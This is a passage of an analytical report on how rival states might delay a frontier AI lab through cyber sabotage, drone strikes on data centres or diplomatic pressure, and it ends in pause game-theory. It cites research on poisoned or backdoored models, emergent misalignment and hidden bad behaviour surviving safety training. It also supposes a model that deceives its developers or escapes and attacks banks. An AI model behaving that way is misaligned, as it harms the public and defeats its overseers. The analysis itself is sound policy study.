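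Once the lab had automated its research, it would recover its lead much faster. An attack that stopped the lab's research for 30 days would let a rival working at human speed catch up by a month, but a lab making ten years of progress a year would regain that month in just over three days. To hold the lab back, the rival would have to keep its research stopped almost all the time.

Slowing one lab would also leave the other two leading American companies running. If an attack on each of the three had an independent 50% chance of success, all three attacks would succeed only one time in eight.

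The United States would probably sabotage the rival's projects in return. MIRI describes two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which the American and Chinese sides have often secretly sabotaged each other's AI work, slowing it but not stopping it. MIRI had not yet seen a game in which hacking, or even military strikes, halted AI development. This is weak evidence, since there have been few games and the people running them decide what an attack achieves.

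### Stuxnet

The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel used against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The worm changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, until they broke. Meanwhile the control room displayed weeks-old recordings of normal readings, so managers blamed human error, according to Aanonsen's *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (2025).

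The attackers wanted to damage the plant gradually, in ways nobody could explain, rather than destroy it all at once, to buy time to bring Iran back to negotiations, as the journalist Kim Zetter explains in Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*.

Stuxnet probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in late 2009 or early 2010. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) inferred this from international inspectors' reports in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*. The loss was about 11% of the 8,692 centrifuges Iran had installed at the peak. Iran was used to replacing broken centrifuges, because up to 10% broke in a normal year. Hundreds of new machines soon arrived, according to Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011). The plant's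 output of enriched uranium rose during the months when the centrifuges were breaking.

Specialists disagree about how much time Stuxnet gained. In a February 2011 analysis quoted by the newspaper Dawn, Albright and colleagues called its effect significant because it had delayed the plant's expansion and used up scarce centrifuges. But they found that it had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium. The Cato Institute reports that Iran's stock grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, and quotes Lindsay's judgement that Stuxnet achieved at best a "temporary slow-down". Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, considers the evidence of damage inconclusive and thinks the attack may even have benefited Iran overall.

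Iran's stock of enriched uranium might have grown even faster without Stuxnet, so its growth doesn't prove that the attack failed. Albright and colleagues noted that output was far below what the centrifuges' designers had intended. But the attack did not stop the programme, and Iran responded by building up its own hacking forces. In 2012 hackers widely believed to be Iranian wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco.

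Equally successful sabotage of a lab's hardware would not delay training much. If a lab lost 11% of its chips, a 90-day run would take about 101 days on the rest. MIRI doubts that an attack would do much more damage than that, because labs use different kinds of hardware run by different organisations, and staff could turn off the power before the damage spread.

A lab would be easier to break into than Natanz, which had no internet connection, but harder to study. Stuxnet's makers could spend years learning about one type of centrifuge, while a lab changes its software constantly.

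### Fast16

Stuxnet broke machines, whereas an attack on training data or weights would leave the machines working but spoil what they produce. The malware fast16 is a closer parallel. *fast16* (April 2026), by the security company SentinelOne, reports that the malware introduced small, systematic errors into high-precision calculations. *Fast16*, a later report by the security company Symantec, confirms that it tampered with simulations of high-explosive detonations, almost certainly to sabotage nuclear weapons research.

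According to Zero Day, the fast16 malware waited until a simulated bomb was close to a nuclear chain reaction, then made the results look too weak. The physicist David Albright, who also studied Stuxnet, thinks that changes of 1–5% would have looked normal but persuaded the engineers that their design had failed. The malware also spread across the local network, so anyone who repeated the simulation on a nearby computer would get the same wrong answer. The target was probably Iran, though Albright can't rule out other countries. The makers were probably the United States, Israel or another ally.

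Stuxnet and fast16 were less than five years apart in age, although SentinelOne originally said that fast16 was at least five years older. The surviving copy of fast16 dates from August 2005, and Stuxnet's makers were registering domains for their operation that November.

There is no public evidence that fast16 delayed a weapons programme. But fast16 does show that sabotage of calculations can escape public notice for two decades, although the victims may have found it sooner. Stuxnet became known only because it accidentally spread beyond Natanz. Other operations may have worked better and stayed secret, so the public record could understate how effective this kind of sabotage is.

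SentinelOne points out that checking the calculations on a separate system would have defeated fast16. A lab could similarly repeat a small part of each training run on isolated machines and compare the results. Two runs rarely match exactly even without tampering, so tiny changes might still go unnoticed, but large ones would be much harder to hide.

### Making engineers doubt themselves

Both pieces of malware also attacked the engineers' confidence. At Natanz, the unexplained failures led to recriminations and the firing of scientists. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that hidden sabotage can persuade a state to give up a project by making it look less likely to succeed. The effect weakens as the target comes to expect sabotage.

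For example, suppose a lab's managers think a new training method has a 50% chance of being sound. A sound method gives a good test result 80% of the time, and an unsound one 20% of the time. After one bad result, the managers should reduce their estimate to 20%, and they might abandon the method. But if they think there is a 50% chance that someone is turning good results into bad ones, they should reduce it only to 40%. If they are certain that someone is doing this, they learn nothing from a bad result and should stay at 50%.

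Even then, the attacker can't safely stop. Without interference, the lab might get a good result, which would raise the managers' estimate to 80%. Similarly, in the model of Vićić and colleagues, an attacker can end up spending resources on sabotage that gains it nothing, because stopping would encourage the target further.

This is a problem for a policy of openly threatening sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want every state to know that its rivals are ready to disrupt dangerous projects, but a lab that expects interference is less likely to abandon a good method after a bad result. A lab is also less likely than a sanctioned government to give up altogether. The model applies only if the target is under some burden, such as sanctions, that it could escape by stopping. A lab that stopped would save its computing costs but lose ground to its competitors, so it would be more likely to drop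 one promising method than to stop competing.

### AI attackers and AI defenders

Cyberattacks on well-defended targets have usually taken a long time to prepare. In a dispute Aanonsen describes, Lennart Maschmeyer argues that hackers must trade speed, intensity and control against each other, so their operations tend to be too slow, weak or unreliable to be very useful. Jason Healey replies that attacks have been limited because states haven't been willing to take bigger risks.

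A state might be willing to take those risks if a foreign lab were nearing decisive capability, but it would have little time to prepare. Stuxnet's makers were at work by late 2005 and didn't get it into Natanz until autumn 2007. A rival that started when it noticed full automation would probably be too late, unless it had broken into the lab years before or AI had greatly shortened the work.

AI is making some of this work easier. Amir's *How the mighty have fallen* (2026) reports that in September 2026 someone published a reconstruction of Stuxnet's source code, apparently made with AI's help. But Stuxnet worked only on particular industrial equipment, and its makers' greater achievement was learning exactly how Natanz operated. A copy of the code doesn't give anyone similar knowledge of a lab.

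Defenders benefit from AI too. SentinelOne's researcher found the fast16 file in 2019 but couldn't decipher it until he and a colleague used AI years later. A lab could have its models search continuously for tampering. Its advantage would be greatest when it was closest to decisive capability, because its private models would then be better than anything the rival had, unless the rival had stolen them. But for now, Anthropic thinks attackers are gaining from AI faster than defenders. AI agents also write code faster than people can check it, which gives saboteurs more places to hide their changes.

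AI will probably make it easier to break into a lab. It is less clear how AI will affect the time damage stays hidden, which matters more for the length of the delay. If AI helped labs find most damage within a day, they would lose little training time even to frequent break-ins.

### A damaged model could be a dangerous one

A damaged AI model might keep working but behave unsafely, whereas a broken centrifuge just stops enriching uranium. Labs mostly judge the progress of a training run by error rates and test scores, which may not reveal a change in how the model treats people. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humanity, which would have been hard to predict from the training data. A year earlier, Anthropic researchers had shown that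 hidden bad behaviour they had deliberately trained into a model could survive standard safety training.

A rival that wanted only to make a model worse at research could make it more dangerous by mistake. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of ending in disaster, and an attack has a 30% chance of leaving damage that the lab doesn't find before using the model. If such damage raises the chance of disaster to 30%, the attack raises the overall chance from 10% to 16%. For a rival that mainly fears loss of control, that increase could outweigh the benefit of a few weeks' delay. Cutting the lab's power would not add this risk, but the lab would notice at once and the host state would be more likely to retaliate.

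The lab might also misdiagnose the problem. If a model started deceiving its developers, the cause might be foreign sabotage, a mistake in training or goals the model had developed. A lab that wrongly blamed hackers could restore an old checkpoint, repeat the run and get the same dangerous model. If it wrongly blamed its own safety methods, it might drop ones that worked. The host state might also accuse a foreign government of tampering that the AI had done itself.

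Automated research would make the damage harder to undo. A damaged model might write the code and choose the data for its successors, so by the time anyone noticed, the lab might have to discard several generations of models. A rival that later stole one of these models could end up running a damaged model. If the attacker realised it had made the lab's AI dangerous, it would have a strong reason to warn the lab, but a useful warning would mean admitting the attack.

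## Would striking data centres, or threatening to, stop the company?

A cyberattack usually leaves a lab's chips intact, so the lab can restart from a checkpoint once it has fixed the problem. An air strike could destroy the chips and the building, which would take months or years to replace, but it would also be far more likely to start a war. The only campaign of air strikes on a private company's data centres, Iran's against Amazon in 2026, came during a war that had already begun.

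### Iran's strikes on Amazon

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. On March 1, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Both belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other organisations. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain.

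The attacks damaged the buildings and cut off power, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further damage. AWS divides each of its regions into at least three zones with separate power and cooling, so the others can take over if one fails. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the drones knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE, which was more than the system could handle. Bahrain lost one zone. The outages disrupted several large UAE banks, two payment companies and Careem, an app for taxis and deliveries. Customers elsewhere noticed little. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) points out that earlier software faults at AWS had caused much wider outages.

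Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked the Bahrain site because AWS hosted American military work there. AWS would not comment. The US military does use AWS, and *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) cites reports that the military had used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, to help identify targets in Iran. But nobody has shown publicly that the Gulf sites did such work. A military contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware said that classified data stays in US-only facilities, though the strikes might have affected contractors' data. Iran's stated reason for attacking Bahrain is also odd because AWS reported only a near miss there, and Iran may have been presenting an accident as a success.

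Iran attacked an Amazon site in Bahrain again on April 1, and the interior ministry confirmed a fire there, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). The next day the Revolutionary Guards said they had also hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). A ceasefire followed but did not hold. In July the Guards claimed to have destroyed the core of Amazon's Bahrain data centre in retaliation for American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant. AWS's status page did not confirm this, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026).

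American and Israeli forces also struck at least two data centres in Tehran, according to the digital rights group SMEX, which cites civil society reports. The Jerusalem Post reported that a strike on March 11 hit the data centre of Bank Sepah, a state bank that pays the armed forces. On April 6 another strike damaged a data centre at Sharif University of Technology. Iranian state media said the centre supported the country's AI platform, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026) quotes a professor there who called Sharif "a purely academic institution" and said all its web services were down. Nobody has published an estimate of how far the Sharif strike set back Iranian AI.

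Amazon's repairs were slow. At the end of April, AWS told customers to expect several more months of disruption, and it had stopped billing them (Tech Newsday, 2026, *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*). On September 15, AWS gave up on recovering data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two zones and promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027 (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups or copying data they could still reach. A lab that kept copies of its checkpoints on another continent could likewise lose a data centre without losing the model.

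### What was different about the Gulf

Iran's drone strikes on Amazon are good evidence that drones can put a large data centre out of action for more than six months. They are much weaker evidence that a rival state would attack a frontier lab in peacetime. The United States was already bombing Iran, so hitting Amazon brought Iran little additional harm, whereas a rival that bombed a lab in peacetime would be starting a war.

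The UAE and Bahrain have no nuclear weapons and are within easy range of Iranian drones. The data centres there were also hosting services for banks and delivery apps rather than training a frontier model. Iran was trying to hurt the United States and its partners, and there is no public sign that its attacks delayed any lab's training.

Amazon could easily afford the loss. It has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). It announced a new $6 billion campus in Louisiana a few weeks before it gave up on the lost data.

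### Hiding, burying and spreading out

A lab that expected an attack could try to hide its data centres, but the biggest ones are already on public maps. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of Stargate UAE, a $30 billion data centre that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi, even though its location was not publicly known. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the map was right, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

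Data centres are also fragile. Their fences, guards and cameras are meant to stop intruders, and their cooling units, generators and gas turbines usually stand in the open. An attacker can shut down a whole site by destroying enough of its cooling, without hitting the chips. Clancy and Naugle (2026) stress in *AI Sovereignty* how much cheaper long-range drones are than data centres. Common estimates put the price of an Iranian Shahed drone at $20,000 to $50,000, so 100 of them would cost at most $5 million. A single Patriot interceptor, which could shoot one down, costs about $4 million.

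Burying a data centre would protect the chips, but few companies in a race would accept the delay. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground site takes three to five years to build, compared with one or two above ground, and that the extra cost would leave less money for chips. Suppose two labs start with equal capacity, and one waits two extra years for a bunker while the other doubles its capacity each year. When the bunker opens, the lab that waited has a quarter of the other's capacity.

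A buried data centre would still have weak points on the surface. A 1-gigawatt site gives off about as much heat as 500,000 two-kilowatt heaters and has to release it outside. It also needs entrances for the staff who replace failed chips, and power lines unless it generates its own electricity. An attacker who couldn't reach the chips could attack these surface points instead, though the company could probably repair them faster than replace a hall full of chips.

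Spreading the chips over many sites is more practical. The UAE had planned a single 5-gigawatt campus on 26 square kilometres of Abu Dhabi, but Reuters reported in September that the project would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering putting some underground, and those with the most sensitive data inside mountains. The new design includes interceptors and jamming equipment against drones and missiles, and probably blast-resistant concrete and spare power and cooling systems. The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, will go ahead on its original site with some added protection.

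Those details came from anonymous sources, and the plan was not final. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not find out how much the changes would cost or how long they would take.

If one hit on a shared power supply could shut down the whole campus, a single successful attack would disable all 5 gigawatts. If the same capacity were split across ten separate 500-megawatt sites, two successful attacks would still leave 4 gigawatts running, but the UAE would have to defend ten places instead of one. Training one model across distant sites is also harder because the chips have to keep exchanging results over long cables, though Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres.

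### How much time would a strike gain?

Suppose a company has eight equal sites and a rival destroys two. The company has lost a quarter of its computing power. If its capacity doubles every year, it will be back at the old level after t years, where

0.75 × 2^t = 1,

which gives t ≈ 0.42, or about five months. Losing four sites would cost it a year. To stop its capacity from growing at all, the rival would have to destroy half of it every year.

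This assumes that the company grows more slowly after the attack because it is doubling a smaller base. If the chips it had already ordered kept arriving on schedule, it would recover in just under four months. In practice the sites are unequal, so a rival would aim for the largest. Recovery would then take much longer, about 16 months if the company lost two sites that held 60% of its chips. A shortage of chips or electrical equipment could add to the delay, because the company could not get replacements just by spending more.

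The training run under way might be delayed less. Suppose the strike comes halfway through a 90-day run that uses all eight sites. The company goes back to its last checkpoint and does the remaining 45 days of work on the six remaining sites, which takes 60 days. The model is then about 15 days late, plus however long the engineers need to reorganise the run. If only four sites were training the model and the other four were serving customers, the company could turn some customers away and use the chips that had been serving them to replace the ones it lost. A company that thought it was close to decisive capability would probably be willing to lose the revenue.

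Automated research would make the strike even less useful. If progress rises with the square root of computing power, as in the earlier example of the thief, a lab that made ten years of progress a year would still make 8.7 after losing a quarter of its chips. A rival working at human speed would keep falling behind almost as fast as before.

Five months could be valuable if the rival had a plan for them, such as finishing a model of its own or getting the host state to negotiate. But a strike might make the host state less willing to negotiate. The host state could take over the lab's work and continue it in secret, as Iraq did with uranium enrichment after Israel bombed Osirak. The rival would then know less about the project than it did before the attack.

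### Attacking a nuclear power

Most of the leading labs' computing power is in the United States, where a strike would carry risks that Iran did not face in Bahrain. A missile fired at Texas from Asia would arrive within about half an hour, and American commanders could not be sure it carried a conventional warhead. They might have to decide how to respond before it landed. Even if they waited, the president might retaliate with nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy review said the United States could consider using nuclear weapons after a major non-nuclear attack on civilian infrastructure.

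Nuclear weapons don't always prevent conventional attacks on the countries that have them. In May 2025 India bombed air bases in Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, and the fighting stopped within days. In June Ukraine used drones smuggled deep into Russia by truck to destroy bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, and India and Pakistan have a long history of limited clashes. An unprovoked attack on an American company would have no such precedent, so neither the attacker nor the United States could be confident where the other would stop.

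Using saboteurs or smuggled drones would avoid the danger of a missile being mistaken for the start of a nuclear war. But they would do less damage, and the attacker would have to hope that investigators couldn't trace the attacks back to it. If each of the three leading American companies had eight equal sites, a rival would have to destroy 12 to halve their combined capacity. It could hardly pass off so many attacks as accidents, and on the assumptions above it would gain only a year.

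A rival could instead attack sites that American companies use in countries without nuclear weapons. This is much less dangerous, but it would stop a training run only if the run was taking place there. A lab that feared an attack could train its most advanced models at home and use its foreign sites to serve customers. An attack could still cost the lab a lot of money, but it would not stop the work the rival feared.

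### What a threat can do by itself

Iran has also tried threats. Ten days after the first strikes on Amazon, Iran's Tasnim news agency listed about 30 sites linked to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies as "enemy technology infrastructure", according to SMEX. On March 31 Iran threatened American technology companies again, and it struck Amazon the next day. On April 3 it threatened Stargate UAE by name, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026). It had not carried out that threat by the time of the ceasefire.

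Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, widened the threat in the autumn. On October 12, Press TV's *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026) reported his warning that Iran would target data centres and AI sites across the region. At the end of November, he told CNN that such attacks could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century", according to Cook's *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (2026). TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad* (2026) reports that he said Iran had already drawn up a list of American economic targets.

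Rezaei's prediction of a crisis is not credible. Stephen N R (2026) notes in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* that Rezaei offered no evidence for it, that Gulf states can shoot down many missiles and drones, and that much of the AI industry is outside the Gulf. Even if Iran destroyed all $30 billion of Stargate UAE, the loss would equal about seven weeks of Amazon's capital spending this year. The threat to attack is more believable, because Iran has done it before.

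Rezaei was trying to prevent another American attack on Iran, and did not ask anyone to stop developing AI. His demand was easier to enforce, because everyone would know whether America had attacked again. A rival that threatened to strike if a lab's AI became too capable would first have to find out how capable it was.

A threat can raise a company's costs before any attack. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war, so the owner of a threatened data centre has to buy special cover or bear the risk. If insurers think a $30 billion site has a 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year, they need to charge at least $300 million a year to cover it. If a threat raises their estimate to 5%, that minimum rises to $1.5 billion. A lender would make a similar calculation and might refuse to finance the site. PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026) warned investors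 about such risks in the first quarter of that year.

Some investors held back. Pure DC, a British data centre operator, paused all its investments in the region after an attack damaged one of its UAE facilities, SMEX reports. Others carried on, including AWS, which said in late August that its first Saudi region was on track to open in December, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026). The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* argues that the Gulf states kept their plans despite the strikes because the reasons for building there had not changed. The UAE's redesign fits that view, since the country still plans to build, though in a different way.

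A rival might do better by encouraging opposition that already exists. Many Americans dislike having data centres near their homes, and Clancy and Naugle warn that an adversary could use propaganda to amplify that resentment, including resentment of the power and water projects the sites need. After Rezaei's interview, some Americans suggested that Iran attack their local data centres instead, TechSpot reports. Planning disputes would have to hold up all of a lab's new sites for a year to delay it as much as losing half its capacity would in the example above, but Washington would be very unlikely to go to war over such disputes.

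Threats also give the target time to prepare. If the UAE spreads out and hardens its sites, Iran will need more weapons to do the same damage in a later war. Threats against foreign sites could persuade companies to build more data centres in the United States, where attacking them would be much more dangerous for a rival.

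## What could a rival gain by pressing the host government?

A rival that doesn't dare attack a lab can try to get the lab's own government to restrain it. The host government can send inspectors into a data centre or make a company stop a training run, and a foreign power can't do either without that government's help. But the host may want the lab to succeed, so the rival has to offer it something in return for agreeing or threaten to penalize it for refusing.

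### Demands and levers

A rival could ask the host government for four things. These requests would ease different fears, and the rival could check compliance more easily for some than for others.

| Demand | Fear it would ease | How the rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| A halt to the most advanced training | Domination and loss of control | With difficulty, since the same chips can also serve customers |
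| Inspection of the lab | Mainly loss of control | By sending inspectors, though they might miss a secret project |
| Access to the model | Domination | By using it |
| A guarantee against domination | Domination | Hardly at all, since it concerns what a future government will do |

A French government that expected American AI to leave France behind might settle for access to it. But the host government is likely to resist demands for access and inspections, which are the easiest to check, because access gives away the lab's advantage and inspectors could pass the lab's secrets to their own governments.

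To back up a demand, a rival could use:

- tariffs, or limits on exports of minerals that the host's industries need;
- control over the supply of chips or of the machines that make them;
- access to its own market, where the lab wants to sell;
- public diplomacy, such as appeals to the host's voters;
- an offer to accept the same limits itself.

Gulf states that have invested in the labs could also complain as shareholders.

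Economic pressure works best when the demand is small. Suppose the host values its lab's lead at 100 and an embargo would cost it 30. The host will refuse to halt the lab, but it might well drop an export restriction that it values at only 20. To get the lab halted, the rival would have to make the embargo more than three times as costly to the host, and embargoes usually hurt the country that imposes them too.

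### Minerals for chips

China has used this kind of pressure successfully. It processes about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that go into magnets for cars, hard drives and missiles. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven of these metals. Ford had to close a Chicago factory for a week in May because it lacked magnets.

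Washington made concessions that summer, lifting new restrictions on selling chip-design software to China and letting Nvidia resume selling China the H20, an AI chip the government had blocked in April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 decision was part of the deal over magnets.

China went further in October 2025. It added five more metals to its export controls and claimed control over foreign goods containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, with special scrutiny of those meant for advanced chips or military AI. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Three weeks later he met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea, and China suspended the October rules for a year. The United States cut a tariff and suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

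China therefore got some chips and some relief from export controls. It got no limits on American labs, and had not publicly asked for any. More chips would help China race but would not slow the leader. Even these gains were uncertain, because chips that Washington had licensed for China still weren't moving in September 2026, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

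Mineral pressure also weakens with use, because it pushes the target to develop other suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth miner, and guaranteed it a minimum price. New mines and refineries take years to build, so China will probably keep this leverage through the period in which forecasters expect automated AI research. If China wanted to use minerals to demand a halt, it would do better to act before those mines and refineries are ready.

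### Warnings over Chinese models

In 2026 the dispute moved to AI models. In July American officials said they would investigate Chinese companies for distillation and might impose sanctions. China's commerce ministry called this "AI hegemony" (Global Times, *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In September, the month American agencies issued their advisory on distillation, China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026).

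Despite the warning, by October 20 the US government had ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI and imposed sanctions over stolen trade secrets. China's commerce ministry protested against both and promised "all necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). On November 16 the US Commerce Department announced further limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. These covered remote access, which lets a Chinese company use chips in another country over the internet. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China threatened countermeasures again the next day.

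The timing may have been tactical, since a meeting between Trump and Xi was only days away (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). The warnings produced no visible concession, though Washington might have done more without them. The rare-earth controls had stopped a car factory, whereas the warnings didn't say what China would do. China also issued them to protect its own companies, not to restrain American ones.

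### What the talks produced

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI came up each time. In May Trump went to Beijing, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). He and Xi discussed AI safeguards but signed nothing, Stan reports. China seemed to have other priorities. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* says Beijing was trying to prolong the trade truce and head off new tariffs and export controls.

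Before the second meeting, in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. He kept chip controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). At the White House, Xi urged that AI stay under human control while Trump resisted new curbs, according to a Business Times headline (*‘Under human control’*, 2026). The governments agreed to set up the alert channel and hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits.

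The two governments could not agree on a name for the subject. The American statement calls it "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, and the Chinese one calls it "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). A more serious problem is that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to report, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

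In November Bessent said that the two countries also expected to share methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He told CNBC that Trump and Xi agreed at the third meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. According to Xinhua, Xi also asked for closer coordination on the security risks of AI (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*,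 2026).

None of this halts development or lets China inspect a lab or access a model. The United States proposed the alert channel, so it isn't evidence that pressure works. The channel could still help in a crisis. If an American model escaped and began attacking Chinese banks, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it hadn't ordered the attack, although Beijing would have to decide whether to believe it. But the channel would reveal little about how close a lab is to decisive capability, because each government chooses what to report.

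### What allies can get by asking

Allies have mostly wanted access. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to a limited group of mostly American organisations. Other governments worried that their banks and power grids would face attacks that only members of this group could prepare for. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and published results that month. The European Commission held talks with Anthropic but still had no access a month later.

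One likely reason for the difference is that Britain could offer expertise the labs find useful. Its institute has tested the leading labs' models since soon after its creation in 2023. But permission to test a model doesn't include access to the weights. The company could withdraw that permission at any time, and Washington could pressure it to do so, so an ally that feared dependence on American AI would still be dependent on it.

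The European Union can also use access to its market as leverage. Under its AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a powerful model on sale in the EU to evaluate it, order the company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the Act mainly covers models on the market. A lab that kept its best model for its own research, as Anthropic does with Model 2, might escape these rules even though foreigners would then have most reason to worry.

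The Netherlands could threaten the supply of chips, because ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. The effect would be slow, since chip factories would keep running the machines they already had and the labs would keep the chips they had already bought. The threat would therefore give the Dutch government strong leverage in a dispute lasting five years, but little in a crisis lasting five months. Carrying it out would also hurt ASML, the country's biggest technology company, which depends on American parts, including light sources that an ASML subsidiary makes in California.

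### When would a pause serve both sides?

A rival could also offer to stop if the host stops. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that a pause can be in each state's own interest if it thinks losing control of superintelligence would be bad enough. This counters the usual objection that each side would do better to cheat.

The model has two states, and each chooses to race or to pause. A state that gets superintelligence first and keeps control of it receives a payoff of 1. The loser receives 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W = 1. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states lose C. A state that wins by racing keeps control with probability s, which Roussel and colleagues set at 0.85. A state that wins after pausing always keeps control.

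The capability gap, Δ, affects who wins. If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Level states have a 50% chance each. Racing while the other pauses brings an advantage, B = (1 − s)/σ. With σ = 0.1, it raises a level state's chance from 50% to 82%.

If P is now a state's own chance of winning when both make the same choice, it does better to pause alongside a pausing rival when

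C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1.

It does better to pause even while the rival races when

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

Suppose the states are level and the winner takes everything. If both pause, each can expect 0.5. A state that races alone can expect 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is about 0.57 if C is 1 and 0.45 if C is 2. It should therefore race in the first case and pause in the second. The formulas give these thresholds for C, measured in multiples of the value of winning safely:

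| State | Pauses if the other pauses | Pauses even if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Either one, when they are level | above 1.6 | above 8.9 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning | always | above 1.4 |
| Follower with a 12% chance of winning | above 3.6 | above 16.4 |

When neither state is ahead and C is below 1.6, both race. If C is above 8.9, both pause regardless of what each expects the other to do. Between those values, each pauses only if it expects the other to, so diplomacy could achieve the most there. In that range, a Chinese offer of a joint pause with inspections might succeed where a threat of tariffs would fail, because the United States would already want to stop if it could be sure that China would too.

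When the leader is far ahead and C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses but the follower races, hoping to overtake it, so the follower is the one that needs persuading. Above 3.6, both pause. A rival that demanded a halt when C was in the lower range would have to show that it wasn't planning to use the time to catch up.

Sharing the benefits of AI would make a pause easier. If the loser kept 30% of what the winner gained (W = 0.7), the thresholds for level states would fall from 1.6 to 0.8 and from 8.9 to 5.9. A guarantee against domination could therefore help bring about a pause by making coming second less frightening.

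The result depends on the generous assumption that pausing removes all the danger. If a state that paused still had a 5% chance of losing control and nothing else changed, the lower threshold for level states would rise from 1.6 to about 2.7. In Tan's model, holding back made no one safer, which is largely why its conclusion was gloomier.

Roussel and colleagues also leave out several practical problems. In their model, the two states choose only once, each is a single decision-maker, and no other country can carry on while they pause. Both use the same value of C, although one government might fear extinction while the other thought the danger was imaginary. They argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries founded from 2023. But much of this evidence predates Trump's return to office,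 and in January 2025 he revoked an order by President Biden that had made companies share safety test results with the government.

### Promises the host could make

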